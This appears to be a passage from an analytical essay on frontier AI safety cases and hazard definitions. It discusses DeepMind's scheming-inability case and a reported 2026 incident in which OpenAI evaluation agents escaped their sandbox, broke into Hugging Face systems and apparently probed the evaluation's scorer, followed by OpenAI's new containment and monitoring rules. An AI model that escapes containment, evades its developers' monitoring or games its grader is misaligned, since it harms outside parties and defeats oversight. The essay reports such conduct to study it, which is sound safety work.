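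Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Older industries usually set limits on risk itself. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers instead use capability as a stand-in for risk. A capability threshold shows that harm is possible, but it often leaves out circumstances such as who is likely to attack and how. This makes safeguards harder to justify, because they are not tied to a particular way people could get hurt. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability tests are a poor way to detect harms that do not depend on performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

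Testers can investigate whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but in 2025 the threshold lacked a fully usable requirement. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Anyone can check whether development has stopped, but OpenAI had not yet written the standard for restarting it.

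Thresholds are still useful for deciding when a requirement applies, and a developer could combine them with named hazards, which would determine what the requirement contains.

### A broad claim with a narrower purpose

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both enough awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

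In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, using the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield helped to develop. DeepMind clarified the safety case's top claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was not otherwise involved.

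They found the top claim very broad, although DeepMind apparently meant it to cover only severe harm from misalignment, where a model's goals differ from its developers' intentions. They could not tell whether the case also covered people misusing a scheming model, or harm from simple mistakes. DeepMind's framework has categories for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, but none for combinations of them. The framework also does not cover harm from mistakes or from several AI systems interacting, both of which DeepMind has written about elsewhere. The breadth of the top claim could hide these gaps, as the heading "steering" did in the aircraft list.

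The reviewers wanted several things from DeepMind before they could judge the argument properly:

- the decision that the safety case was meant to support, and the share of the total risk it covered
- a definition of severe harm
- a description of the system, including whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails
- a description of its users and their supervision, since "internal deployment" could mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
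- how long the case would remain valid, given that DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacks
- the hazard analysis and the safety requirements behind the argument.

Most of these are questions about the system boundary and the losses, which STPA analysts settle before they write any hazards. The definition of severe harm shows why the order matters. DeepMind has described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and believes society should decide which ones qualify. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which differs from both of OpenAI's.

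| Who defines it | Harm that counts as severe |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident |
| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or losses above $1 billion, from one incident |

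An accident that killed 200 people would meet the second and third definitions but not the first. Two developers could therefore both claim in their safety cases to rule out "severe harm" and mean quite different things by it.

The reviewers also recommend that outsiders identify independently how a system could cause harm before comparing their findings with the developer's. Their own search found a counterexample to DeepMind's premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. This happened without anyone hiding anything, because the company had privileged access to other people's machines and the ordinary checks failed. The reviewers' second example is weaker by their own standard, because the trading firm Knight Capital lost just over $460 million in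 2012, less than half their $1 billion threshold.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacks exceptional stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in real use. They recommend a tighter top-level claim, more realistic tests, and evidence about how the company develops and supervises the model as well as about the model itself. They also want outside review to become normal, with trusted reviewers given controlled access to confidential material.

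Some of these demands may have been premature. The reviewers applied the standard for a decision to deploy a model, but they didn't know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make such a decision or had published it as research. They also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument and its possible flaws, and that openness made their criticism possible.

### When does a fault become a hazard?

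Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that safety cases for advanced AI are inconsistent about what a hazard is. Their example is goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that does not match what they want. They ask whether it counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides.

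Under Leveson and Thomas's worst-case definition, an agent acting on the wrong goal is in a hazardous state even if it happens to do no damage. Stakeholders may decide to deal only with very large losses, but they should make that choice openly when they list the losses.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues supports its claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Novel attacks are the template's residual category. The template supports the claim directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Any claim about an "other" category has the same problem.

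Their own illustration has a similar weakness. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the claims beneath it cover two "hazardous events", deceptive alignment and CBRN capabilities. A capability isn't an event, even by their own definition, and the diagram leaves out every other kind of catastrophe. They offer it only as a basic example, but a developer who copied it would need to add a claim that the list of hazards is complete.

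### Testing the categories on a real intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. On that account, the agents' own behaviour, rather than a malicious user, caused the attack.

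The reported damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but the behaviour fits several of OpenAI's categories. The judgements in the second column are inferences from OpenAI's definitions.

| OpenAI's category | Does the intrusion fit? | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High threshold | Probably, since the agents carried out an attack from start to finish | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |
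| Long-range autonomy | Yes, if they worked for days without direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Probably, since they got past their containment | Safeguards that hold up against the behaviour once OpenAI has discovered it |
| Loss of control, in the governance framework | Yes, since they evaded their developer's controls | Mitigation to an acceptable level, judged by tiers that are mostly exploratory |

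OpenAI had described the danger in 2025, when it warned in its cybersecurity entry that a model with long-range autonomy might bypass technical safeguards such as sandboxing or monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to manage. But the warning is in the column that explains the risk. The next column, which sets the requirements, lists safeguards against a misaligned model only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is debatable whether 1,200 agents in an evaluation count as a deployment.

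OpenAI had already been in a dispute over that requirement. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in February experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only when the cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown. That phrase appears in the cybersecurity entry's explanation of the risk, not in its list of requirements. Fortune notes that the agents in July reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower reading.

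The wording left a gap at a dangerous stage. OpenAI's framework calls for testing what an attacker could get from a model by using a version that almost never refuses and has the best available tools. If the July evaluation followed that method, the agents were at their most capable and least restrained before deployment. Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to release and pay too little attention to its development.

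OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, confirmed part of the gap. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

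### From a capability to a named hazard

An analyst using STPA could write the July event as the hazard "an agent under test acts on a system outside its test environment". An observer can check this from network records without deciding how capable the model is or whether the run counts as a deployment. Inverting the hazard gives the requirement that agents under test must not reach outside systems. As with aircraft separation, there is a second requirement that if an agent does reach one, somebody must detect it and stop the run.

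In August, OpenAI changed both its containment and its monitoring. It now requires stronger isolation for runs that execute code written by a model, and it has designed its network controls so that a single compromised component does not give access to the internet. It also requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of its model Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A managed "other" category needs a default action of this kind. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models it covers.

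OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system to check whether it would have helped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a future incident.

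The framework has changed more slowly. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached a Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company could not rule out that Astra, a new model that had no part in the July incident, had reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI still described changes to the framework as future work, intended to bring the new safeguards together "across training and deployment". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical.

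OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a later post, arranges its safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. This makes an evaluation harder to overlook, because every evaluation run belongs to some stage, whatever the model can do, but it does not specify which hazards OpenAI looks for at each stage.

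The two-part requirement was soon tested again. In September, isolation failed again when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet, but this time someone was in a position to stop the run. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.
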